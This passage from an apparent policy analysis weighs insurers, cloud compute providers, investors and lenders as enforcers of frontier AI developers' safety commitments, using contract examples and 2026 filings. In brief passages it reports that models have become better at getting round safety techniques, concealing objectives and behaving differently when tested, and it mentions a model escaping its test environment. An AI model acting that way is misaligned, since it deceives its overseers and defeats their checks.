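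The FRONTIER Act doesn't require developers to buy insurance. Weil thinks an amendment could connect its audits to compulsory cover.

His plan works only to the extent that developers are liable for the harm their models do. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that senior figures around the Trump administration prefer existing liability law to new safety rules. But courts have few precedents for deciding whether the developer or the user should pay when an agent causes harm. If courts mostly blame users, a developer's insurer will have little to lose.

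### Objections to relying on insurers

**Insurers have little data on AI losses.** Known losses range from the 812 Canadian dollars that a chatbot's mistake cost Air Canada to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before either had a loss history. Insurers can charge extra for risks they cannot assess, which gives developers a reason to make their models easier to evaluate.

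Nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be roughly right, while the latest government report at the time put it at one per 20,000, according to Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. Trout, who now works for AIUC, nevertheless accepts that AI changes so fast that insurers may struggle to price individual systems. They might have to rely on crude measures such as a company's size. A premium based on size could discourage reckless growth, but it would not reward a developer for keeping its safety commitments, so insurers would have to use warranties and inspections for that.

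**The worst losses exceed any insurer's capital.** COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion of available capital, and Trout's research suggests that no single company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover. Catastrophe bonds could add some money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that investors put up collateral, which they could lose if a specified AI disaster occurred.

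An insurer that sells a $500 million policy pays the same whether the damage is $500 million or $5 trillion, so it has no financial reason to demand safeguards that only reduce damage above that amount. Weil concedes this, and would add government oversight of extreme risks and make insurers liable for false risk assessments. He also argues that the same precautions often prevent both small and large disasters. This is convincing for containment, since a model that escapes its test environment might do a little damage or a great deal. It is less convincing for the sample promise, which is about biology, because an insurer worried mainly about hacking claims might not care whether the Tester gets its 30 days.

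**Developers may be unable to pay for the harm they cause.** Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, because a victim who wins in court can collect little from it. Weil wants insurance partly so that more money is available to pay victims. Trout doubts that this would change much for the largest developers, whose assets already far exceed the $20 billion that insurers could offer. OpenAI's valuation of about $1.4 trillion supports his view, though a disaster could destroy much of that value just when victims needed the money. Insurance might provide most of the compensation when a small developer causes harm, but for the largest developers, the insurer's inspections probably matter more than its payments.

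**Insurers may exclude a risk instead of managing it.** The recent filings make this a serious objection. A law could specify which risks a policy must cover, but if no insurer was willing to sell that policy, developers would have to shut down or turn to captives. Trout proposes an insurance requirement that would cover only catastrophic risks and forbid developers to rely on their own captives. He hopes it would lead them to form a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own jointly. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani et al., 2026) proposes a mutual that would enforce safety standards and review its members' incidents.

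A mutual insurer owned by AI developers would give these rivals a financial reason to watch each other. But they might agree on weak standards, or on strict ones that mainly burden newcomers. Expelling a careless member could be difficult because American antitrust law would not let the mutual exclude companies arbitrarily.

### Whether insurers make their customers safer

*Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) makes the optimistic case that private insurers are sometimes better than governments at collecting the information needed to set safety standards and check that people follow them, and that they can then use premiums and conditions to reward care. A condensed version for the Cato Institute adds that government regulators are not paid for performance.

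Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more sceptical. The failures they describe, as Trout summarises them, include insurers underpricing risks to win customers, encouraging box-ticking, or helping policyholders hide information. They also question what should count as success. People tend to take less care when someone else will pay for the damage (moral hazard), so an insurer that inspects its customers may only be undoing the carelessness that its own policy encouraged.

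The useful comparison is between an insured company and the same company without insurance. Trout expects insurance to improve safety mainly by preventing catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, because customers and competitors put little pressure on companies to prevent them. This reasoning fits frontier AI quite well, but the prediction is based on theory and on other industries.

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, and its first two decades are discouraging. Woods and Moore interviewed nine underwriters at the Lloyd's of London market and reviewed earlier research. One study they cite found that 45% of the pricing formulas insurers had filed with American regulators ignored information security. Policies also imposed few security duties on policyholders. When one insurer refused to pay a policyholder that had left its systems on factory settings, a common reaction was that the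 policyholder should have negotiated to remove the condition that allowed the refusal.

Brokers, who help companies find insurance, tended to send clients to the insurers that asked the fewest questions. This is a difficulty for Weil, who expects developers to seek out lenient auditors in the same way. A careless insurer eventually loses money on its mistakes, but when losses are rare it may collect premiums for years first. Insurers could agree on a common minimum standard, though Woods and Moore warn that this might break competition law. Trout is less worried, because insurers have a partial exemption from American antitrust law.

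Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, made lax underwriting expensive, and the market then improved. Woods finds in *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance* that the losses made room for insurers that could price the risk and push customers towards better security. Trout reports that insurers now continuously scan customers' systems for weaknesses and have come to require the same controls, such as a second proof of identity at login. But liability insurers still benefit from reducing lawsuits, even when this doesn't reduce harm. Some have supplied lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. An insurer that enforces a safety promise should therefore have no power to keep the Tester's report secret.

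### Nuclear liability pools

Nuclear insurers have more influence over safety, but the state designed much of their market. Private insurers would not cover commercial reactors at a price that power companies could afford, so the US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Each reactor operator now carries private insurance, and if an accident costs more than this insurance covers, every operator in the country has to contribute. The law caps the industry's liability at the total of the insurance and these contributions, and victims would have to look to the federal government for anything more.

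American Nuclear Insurers, a joint company, covers some of the nuclear industry's risks, and Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual, covers others. Insurers inspect plants and rate their safety. Trout partly credits them for a more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents. Their share of the credit is hard to determine because a federal regulator also oversees every plant.

The second layer is probably the most useful idea for AI, because it makes each company pay for its rivals' accidents. AIUC and its co-authors sketch a similar arrangement, with about $500 million of private insurance per developer and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. If five developers shared a $20 billion pool equally, each could owe $4 billion for a disaster that another caused. Each developer's board would then have a strong reason to ask whether the others were keeping their safety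 commitments. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a related proposal for shared liability, under which developers might form mutuals or agree to share safety technology.

Government backing may lead insurers and developers to take less care if taxpayers will pay for the worst losses. AIUC and its co-authors warn that the American scheme for terrorism insurance works in practice as a subsidy, and they cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. They prefer the nuclear model, in which the industry pays first. But a nuclear accident is easier to define than an AI one. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places, whereas one faulty model could harm thousands of businesses. The law would have to specify in advance what counts as an AI catastrophe and who decides that one has happened.

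### Insurers against the five tests

| Test | Voluntary policy | Compulsory policy from an outside insurer | Mutual owned by developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can detect a breach | Often only after a claim | Usually, if the policy requires audits | Usually, though members may hide secrets from rivals |
| Has the right to act | Yes, if the policy contains the promise | Yes, if the policy contains the promise | Yes, but expelling a member may be difficult |
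| Has reason to act | For covered losses, up to the limit | For covered losses, up to the limit | Stronger, because members share each other's losses |
| Can impose a large enough cost | Rarely, unless customers insist on cover | Yes, if the developer cannot operate without cover | Yes, if the law requires membership |
| Cannot be removed | Fails, since the developer can leave | Partly, since the developer can switch insurers | Mostly, unless the members weaken it together |

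A private agreement can improve on the first column without waiting for a law. The policy could make the sample promise a warranty, require the Tester to send its report straight to the insurer, and run for several years without letting the developer cancel. The developer's largest customers could require the policy in their own contracts and ask the insurer to tell them if it ends. Cancellation would then put at risk sales worth far more to the developer than a $15 million saving on premiums.

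## Giving enforcement power to compute providers

A developer that loses access to chips can't run its models, whereas one that loses its insurance can keep running them while its customers decide whether to leave. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the finished model also needs chips to answer users. Developers rent much of this computing capacity, or compute, from providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run the data centres. A court might take months to order a developer to withdraw a model, but a provider could revoke the developer's access to its machines the same day.

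*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $184 million a day. If a provider that handled 25% of this business cut Anthropic off, and Anthropic could not move the work, Anthropic would lose more than $400 million of revenue in nine days.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) was the first full statement of the idea. It proposes that governments use compute providers much as they use banks against money laundering. Providers would secure the models on their machines, keep records, check what customers were doing and cut off those that broke the rules. Most of the plan depends on legislation, but a private contract could start from the paper's suggestion that a provider could write safety conditions into its own terms of service.

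### What a provider can see

Providers already collect a lot of information for billing and maintenance. The table follows the categories that Heim and colleagues use.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity | Yes, though a customer can fake some of it | Who is renting the chips |
| Number of chips and hours of use | Yes, and a customer can hardly alter it | The most computing the customer could have done |
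| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes | Whether the work looks like training or serving |
| How hard each chip is working | Some providers record it | The same, more precisely |
| Code, data and test results | No, unless the customer gives access | What the model is, and whether anyone tested it |

The second row is enough for a rough estimate of how large a model the customer could have trained. Write *N* for the number of chips, *F* for the operations each can perform per second at full speed, *u* for the share of that speed it actually reaches, and *T* for the time in seconds. The total number of operations is

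*N* × *F* × *u* × *T*.

If a developer rents 100,000 chips for 30 days, and each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but averages 40% of that, the total is about 10²⁶ operations. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, made developers report training runs at that level. A developer could hide a large run by splitting it between providers. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that providers also watch the rate of computing, which would still look unusually high even if the run were split, and share some information with each other.

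Pretraining also leaves a recognisable pattern. Tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data in regular ways and communicate little with the internet. In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, software used only technical readings from the machines to identify which of ten types of AI model was running, with 95% accuracy. But the researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves under controlled conditions, and a customer with something to hide would disguise its work. An error rate of 5% is also high when each error could mean falsely accusing a customer. The patterns change as training methods do, so a provider would have to keep updating its software.

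This makes providers better at checking some promises than others. When Anthropic postponed pretraining its next frontier model until January, its providers were probably the outsiders best placed to notice if it had started early. A provider would be much less useful for checking the sample promise. When the developer in the example released its model on 10 April, four days too soon, its provider might have seen more traffic but could not have known that a new model had caused it or that the Tester's report was still unfinished.

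Confidential computing might eventually narrow this gap. It uses a sealed area of a chip to prove a chosen fact about the work, such as that a certain test ran, while hiding the code and data. In principle, a provider could use it to confirm that the model on its machines has the same digital fingerprint as the one the Tester examined. When Heim and colleagues wrote, nobody had fully proved these methods in commercial use. Until someone does, a provider needs an auditor to tell it about most breaches.

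### The steps of a suspension

The provider first needs a contractual ground for suspending service, because suspending without one would breach its own contract. For the sample promise, that ground would be the release of a Covered Model before the Tester's report. Anthropic has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments into the 2030s. It can end those agreements if the supplier seriously breaches them and doesn't fix the breach, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). A wrongful suspension might therefore let Anthropic out of a contract worth more than $100 billion.

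The provider must then give notice so that the developer can save the progress of any training run and warn its customers. But longer notice also lets the developer move more work elsewhere. Two days might be a reasonable compromise.

A suspension could lose its advantage over a court if the provider had to wait for proof of a breach. The Decider in the sample promise has 14 days to rule, so a ruling requested on 10 April could arrive as late as 24 April, ten days after the Tester had published. To act sooner, the provider would need simpler proof. The Tester could certify on 10 April that its report was not out, and the provider could give notice that day and cut the developer off on 12 April. The provider would restore service when the report appeared on 14 April, or earlier if the developer withdrew the model. The Decider could rule afterwards on whether the suspension was justified. The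 contract should protect a provider that relied on the certificate in good faith, because otherwise the provider will prefer to wait for the ruling.

Cutting off a developer's computing is technically easy but crude. Providers routinely block accounts, but Heim and colleagues found that they could not block a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. Blocking the whole account would also shut down older models that had passed every test, and the business services that rely on them. The provider could instead reduce the developer's capacity by, for example, 20%, but the developer would then choose what to drop and would probably keep its profitable new model running. A full cut-off is therefore most useful as a threat, which the developer can avoid by withdrawing the new model during the notice period.

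Finally, the developer will try to move the work to other suppliers. Anthropic has spent years building software that spreads its work across several clouds and types of chip, partly to depend less on any one supplier (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Even so, PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move away from SpaceX's data centres would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, and that was before Anthropic greatly enlarged the arrangement. A large training run is especially hard to move because its chips have to be close together. Serving customers is easier to spread around, if another supplier has chips to spare. One supplier's suspension clause may therefore disrupt the developer for only a few days, whereas the same clause in every major supply contract could take a model off the market.

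### The rights providers have now

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and rents part of its Colossus data centres to xAI's rival Anthropic. In May, Musk said on X that SpaceX could take its chips back if Anthropic's AI did things "that harm humanity" (quoted by Willison). As Musk describes it, this is a right to suspend compute on safety grounds. Fortune (2026) and Euronews (2026) noted that the right did not appear in the press release and that nobody had confirmed it was in the contract.

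Even if the contract contains those words, they would make a poor enforcement clause. They set no test for harm to humanity, require no evidence and name no independent party to decide. Willison assumes Musk would decide, and calls the arrangement a new kind of supply risk for Anthropic.

SpaceX also has a simpler right to end the agreements without giving a reason. According to its share prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), either party could do so on 90 days' notice. The companies have since changed the terms. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculate in *Anthropic and SpaceX* that the earliest either side can now leave is early April 2027 under one agreement and the end of May under the other. SpaceX could use this right against a developer that had become persistently reckless, but it is far too slow to deal with a model released four days early.

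A provider that can cancel for any reason can easily do so for reasons unrelated to safety. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya suggested in November that if compute became scarce, SpaceX could cancel and offer Anthropic a new contract at two or three times the price. Musk replied that the clause works both ways, since SpaceX would lose income if compute became cheap, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026). SpaceX can also take chips back for its own Grok models, as The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* points out. If SpaceX cut Anthropic off and cited safety, outsiders would have good reason to question its motives.

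Anthropic's agreements with the three big cloud providers are much harder to leave, but the published conditions are about when Anthropic may leave. They don't settle whether a provider may suspend Anthropic over a safety breach, and anyone who wants to rely on that power would need to see the clause that grants it.

Compute contracts already attach consequences to missed dates. Google also rents chips from SpaceX, and according to Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, its agreement let it leave, or take fewer chips for a lower fee, if SpaceX missed a September delivery. A safety clause could attach similar consequences to a missing test report.

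### Two customers that lost their cloud service

Cloud companies have cut off customers for breaking their terms, though the best-known cases did not involve frontier developers. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon suspended the social network Parler with about a day's notice, accusing it of failing to remove posts encouraging violence. Parler sued, arguing that its contract gave it 30 days to fix any breach. In *Parler v. Amazon Web Services*, a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service, because other terms let Amazon suspend a customer immediately. Parler came back online with another host about five weeks after the suspension.

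Amazon suspended Parler quickly, which is encouraging for using suspension as a remedy, but Parler was a small customer, so Amazon gave up very little revenue. A frontier developer with no other supplier would find it much harder than Parler did to replace its computing capacity, but most frontier developers already have other suppliers.

Microsoft's case is more relevant to the problem of proving what a customer does. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft investigated without opening the customer's data and found support for parts of the report in its own business records, including evidence that the unit used storage in the Netherlands. In September it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services, but the unit had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere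 by then. Microsoft could confirm a good deal from its records once journalists had told it what to look for, but the investigation took weeks, which gave the unit time to leave.

### Suppliers that are also investors and rivals

Anthropic's prospectus shows how much the company and its suppliers depend on each other. An amendment of 10 November put its purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic could avoid paying some of this by ending the agreements it can cancel. The table combines figures from Sean, Zinner and Forlini for four of the suppliers.

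| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | When Anthropic can leave | Other ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 | After a serious breach by Google | Shareholder, rival and customer; may provide up to $20 billion more in finance |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, to April 2036 | After a serious breach by Amazon | Shareholder, lender, rival and customer; may provide up to $15 billion more |
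| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, to mid-2033 | After a serious breach by Microsoft; can also drop capacity that never arrives | Shareholder, rival and customer |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 | Rival |

A supplier that depends on a customer's payments will hesitate to suspend that customer. Sean calculates that Anthropic's commitment to Amazon equals about 19% of the future business that Amazon's cloud division had under contract at the end of September. SpaceX makes more than half its money from renting compute to Anthropic and Google (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*). Anthropic alone will owe SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready, so a ten-day suspension could cost SpaceX about $1 billion if payments stopped.

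However, a suspension need not stop the payments. Anthropic owes the three big cloud providers a minimum payment whether or not it uses the capacity. If a contract kept the full minimum due during a suspension for the customer's own breach, the supplier could switch off the chips and still collect the money. The supplier might also rent the chips to someone else in the meantime, but the contract should then credit that rent to the developer so that the supplier has no reason to look for breaches.

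A supplier that both owns shares in a developer and competes with it has conflicting interests. Google's stake in Anthropic loses value if Anthropic suffers, but customers who leave Anthropic may well switch to Google's Gemini. Neither interest bears on whether Anthropic broke a promise, so the supplier should have no say in that question. The Tester and the Decider would establish whether there was a breach, and the supplier would have to carry out any suspension. An insurer or a lender could hold the supplier to this duty if the supplier signed the same agreement and had to pay for failing to act.

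Heim and colleagues worried most about providers that belong to a developer or have close financial ties to one, because both companies profit from rapid progress and have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They suggested outside inspections, whistleblower protection and perhaps licences for providers. These safeguards are sensible, but most require government action.

### Developers with their own data centres

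Google, Meta and SpaceX run their own large data centres, and a company will not cut off its own computing power for breaking its safety commitments. A chip maker such as Nvidia has some power over companies that buy its chips, but that power is mostly limited to withholding future deliveries.

A developer that owns data centres may still need to rent capacity. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month for extra capacity. But from 2027 Google can end the deal with 90 days' notice, and losing the rented capacity would slow Google down but not stop it.

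Anthropic is moving in the same direction. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, partners will find the sites and power and manage the data centres, while Anthropic leases the capacity. Forlini reports that it has agreed to pay $125.2 billion in rent. These partners could still suspend service if their leases allowed it, and they are less likely than Google or Amazon to sell a competing model. But as Anthropic adds suppliers, each one controls a smaller share of Anthropic's capacity. Anyone who wants a suspension clause in these leases should ask for it before the parties sign.

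### Compute providers against the five tests

| Test | Big cloud with a long contract | SpaceX | Developer's own data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can detect a breach | Sees heavy use, but rarely a missed test | Sees heavy use, but rarely a missed test | Fails, since no outsider sees the records |
| Has the right to act | Only if the contract includes the promise | Can leave for any reason, but slowly | Fails |
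| Has reason to act | Weak, unless payments continue | Mixed, since it loses rent but may gain as a rival | Fails |
| Can impose a large enough cost | Yes, if the developer cannot move the work | Yes, if the developer cannot move the work | Fails |
| Cannot be removed | Mostly, while minimum payments run | Partly, since Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice | Fails |

Large cloud providers do unusually well on the last test. Anthropic could dismiss an auditor or change insurers within a year or so, but it must pay Amazon until 2036. A suspension clause in its contract with Amazon could outlast several generations of models if the two companies could not delete it without the consent of the sample promise's independent trustee.

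## Giving enforcement power to investors and lenders

Amazon, Google and Microsoft own shares in Anthropic and supply its computing power, but their shares give them very little say over the company. Their influence comes mostly from contracts. Putting money into a developer can bring five powers, and an investor may have one without the others.

| Power | Who holds it | What triggers it | What it costs the company |
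|---|---|---|---|
| Votes and board seats | Whoever the company's charter names | Nothing, since voters need no breach | Managers may lose their jobs |
| Covenants | Lenders, and investors who negotiate them | Breach of a stated term | Fees, higher interest or early repayment |
| Instalments | An investor that still owes money | A missed condition | The cost of finding the money elsewhere |
| Benefit corporation suits | Stockholders with a minimum holding | Directors who ignore the public benefit | Usually a court order, not damages |
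| Securities claims | Buyers of the shares, and the federal regulator | A false or misleading statement that matters to investors | Damages or a fine |

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic filed one on 26 October 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported that the offering closed on 20 November, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, privately bought another $26.0 billion of non-voting stock at the same price.

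Anthropic's S-1 filing opens with a letter in which the founders recall holding back their most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, argues that Anthropic sells trust to banks, insurers and drugmakers, so investors are betting on that sort of restraint. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He also reads the filing as ruling out most slowdowns unless the whole industry slows down too.

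Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company also says that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline. Gadinis notes that Anthropic also admits that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test and that its monitoring does not cover every deployment.

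### Who can outvote whom

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | At most 49.9% of the general vote, however many shares exist |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
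| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one |

The general vote elects the directors whom the trust does not choose. Anthropic warns that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports two exceptions. If most of the founders cannot agree, their share of the vote is split in the same proportions as the public's. Their share also disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

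Shareholders with ordinary votes can do far more. In 2021 the hedge fund Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02% of the oil company ExxonMobil, won three board seats because large index funds backed its candidates. An investor who wanted stricter safety practices at Anthropic could win over every public shareholder in a similar campaign and still lose the vote to the founders.

### The trust, and who can overrule it

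The Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Four of its five seats were filled in October, and the trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. At that time, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of two directors the trust had chosen, the pharmaceutical executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell.

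This is real power over a careless management, but the trust exercises it slowly and indirectly. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise, or they can replace directors, and the new directors might then overrule the chief executive. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, writes that the prospectus does not make clear who makes the final decision on releasing a powerful but dangerous model. Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance, without much expertise in AI safety.

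Stockholders can overrule the trustees. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that when Anthropic set up the trust, a large enough majority of stockholders could amend its terms without the trustees' consent. The article calls this power "a kind of failsafe", and the majority required was to grow over time. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), the blogger loops found no such override in the company's charter shortly before the offering. The override is presumably in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

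Mowshowitz reads the registration statement to mean that the founders and employees can now overrule the trust by acting together. That leaves outside investors with little chance of removing the trust by themselves, which should ease fears that shareholders will demand faster releases. But the founders and employees' power to overrule the trust also limits its ability to restrain Anthropic's own staff. If enough founders leave, nobody will hold the 50.1% vote, and the trust will gain much more control.

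Stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough can also enforce the trust agreement. But *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation* reports secondhand that this power matters only when the trust breaks its own rules. It would not help a stockholder who complained that Anthropic had skipped a test.

### OpenAI and SpaceX

OpenAI, still a private company, gives its controlling body more explicit power over safety. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove all of the company's directors. Stokel-Walker reports that, under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. Ordinarily, though, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough, and many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.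 One critic told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to change the agreement before selling shares to the public.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion when it went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, SpaceX is not a public benefit corporation, so its directors have no equivalent duty to weigh a public purpose against profit. Gadinis quotes a passage from its prospectus that presents the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes of its chatbot Grok as giving users "greater flexibility and control". An investor can therefore hardly claim that SpaceX misled anyone into expecting caution from Grok.

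### Covenants and what follows a breach

A lender could enforce the sample promise without a vote by including it in the loan agreement as a covenant. The developer that released its model four days early, on 10 April, would then be in default. The lender could waive the breach for a fee, raise the interest rate, stop lending, or demand immediate repayment. Many loans also contain a cross-default clause, which makes a default on one loan a default on others, so a single early release could put the developer in default on much more debt.

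Evidence from other industries shows that lenders influence what companies do. Chava and Roberts (2008), in *How Does Financing Impact Investment?*, studied American companies whose loans required a minimum net worth or a minimum ratio of short-term assets to short-term debts. They compared companies that fell slightly below the minimum with similar ones that stayed slightly above it. After a breach, companies cut investment sharply, by about 1% of their capital each quarter. The cuts were concentrated in companies where lenders had most reason to distrust the managers or knew least about the business.

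Lenders rarely had to call in the loan, because the threat of doing so was enough. Nini, Smith and Sufi (2012), in *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, found that companies were also more likely to replace their chief executives after a breach, and that the companies' performance then tended to improve.

These results carry over to frontier AI only in part. Breaches of the covenants that Chava and Roberts studied were signs that lenders might not be repaid, whereas a lender may expect full repayment from a developer that skips a biology test. The lender then has good reason to waive the breach for a fee. The borrowers in the study also needed their lenders more than Anthropic would. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed, and the share sales brought in another $118 billion or so before costs, so it could repay most lenders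 rather than accept their demands.

Whoever finances data centres may be better placed to enforce safety commitments. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts Anthropic's future compute and infrastructure leases at $417 billion. The banks lending to Anthropic's landlords could ask for covenants in those leases.

### Loans tied to a non-financial target

Banks already make sustainability-linked loans, whose interest rate falls if the borrower meets a target, such as lower emissions, and often rises if it misses. The adjustment is usually between 0.025 and 0.1 percentage points. On a $10 billion loan, an adjustment of 0.05 points is worth $5 million a year. The rate on that loan would have to rise by four points to cancel, within a year, the $400 million gain from an early release.

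The targets are also often weak. In 2023 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority warned banks about poor incentives, unambitious targets and conflicts of interest in the market for sustainability-linked loans. A bank may accept an easy target because the loan counts towards its own green lending goals. *ESG Lending* (Kim, Kumar, Lee and Oh, 2022) found that borrowers whose loans disclosed little about their targets tended to perform worse on environmental and social measures afterwards. *Who Benefits from Sustainability-linked Loans?* (Du, Harford and Shin, 2023) found little sign that the loans improved borrowers' performance.

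Environmental scores are crude, and companies that choose these loans differ from those that don't, so the studies cannot rule out some benefit. Still, a bank could advertise a "safety-linked" loan whose target is for an AI developer to publish a safety framework it has already published. The sample promise at least avoids such an easy target, because it requires a new test and a new report for each covered model.

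### Paying in instalments

An investor can instead promise a large sum and hold part of it back until the developer meets a condition. AI companies have accepted such terms for commercial reasons. In 2025, SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, but the total could have shrunk to $20 billion if OpenAI had not finished restructuring by the end of the year. OpenAI finished restructuring in October.

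The same structure would work for the sample promise. Google and Amazon may still put billions more into Anthropic, and either could have made its later payments depend on the Tester's certificates. Withholding money is also easier than recovering it, because a developer that thinks the investor is wrong has to sue.

But if the developer can raise the money elsewhere, a withheld instalment costs it much less than the face value, because it loses only the extra expense of replacing the money. Withholding $5 billion therefore outweighs a $400 million gain only if that extra expense is above 8% of the sum withheld. A young company short of cash might well face that, but one with over $200 billion probably would not. The investor also loses this power after making the last payment.

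### Suits under benefit corporation law

Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated public benefit. Anthropic's is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly so that humanity benefits in the long run. In *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, decided in July 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery contrasted this balancing duty with the duty of ordinary corporate directors, who must focus on stockholder wealth. So Anthropic's directors can give up profits for safety without breaching their duty to stockholders.

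Making them do so is much harder. Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, stockholders can sue over the balancing duty only if together they own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

Going public therefore changed who could sue Anthropic. At its May valuation of $965 billion, 2% of its stock was worth about $19 billion. At the offering price, the $2 million threshold is 24,097 shares, which a small pension fund or a rich individual could buy. OpenAI has not listed its shares, so at a valuation of $1.4 trillion its stockholders would together need to hold about $28 billion in stock. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would apparently not meet the threshold, because it holds a single share with no economic rights.

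A stockholder who meets the threshold still has a weak case. The statute protects directors whose decision was informed, free of personal conflicts, and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it. A board that read a memo about the early release and thought the risk was small would probably win. Even if the board lost, its directors would not normally be liable for damages for failing to balance competing interests, so the stockholder would mostly be asking a court to order the company to reconsider.

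Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) think Anthropic has wide leeway to judge how well it serves the public. The public cannot sue under the statute. Anthropic concedes in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its legal form makes directors directly accountable only to stockholders, which is partly why it created the trust.

### When a safety statement becomes a securities claim

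A developer can violate securities law by misleading investors about a safety promise, but not merely by breaking the promise. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought registered shares sue if the registration statement was materially false when it took effect. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. For later statements, such as annual reports and press releases, buyers generally rely on the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which requires them to show intent or recklessness.

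Damages can be far larger than any of the sums in the previous sections. Section 11 damages are broadly the fall in the share price below the offering price, to the extent that the false statement caused it. If disclosure of the truth about a safety failure lowered Anthropic's share price from $83 to $73, buyers of the 1.127 billion shares could have lost up to $11.3 billion. Google and the other private buyers could not sue under section 11, because their shares were not registered.

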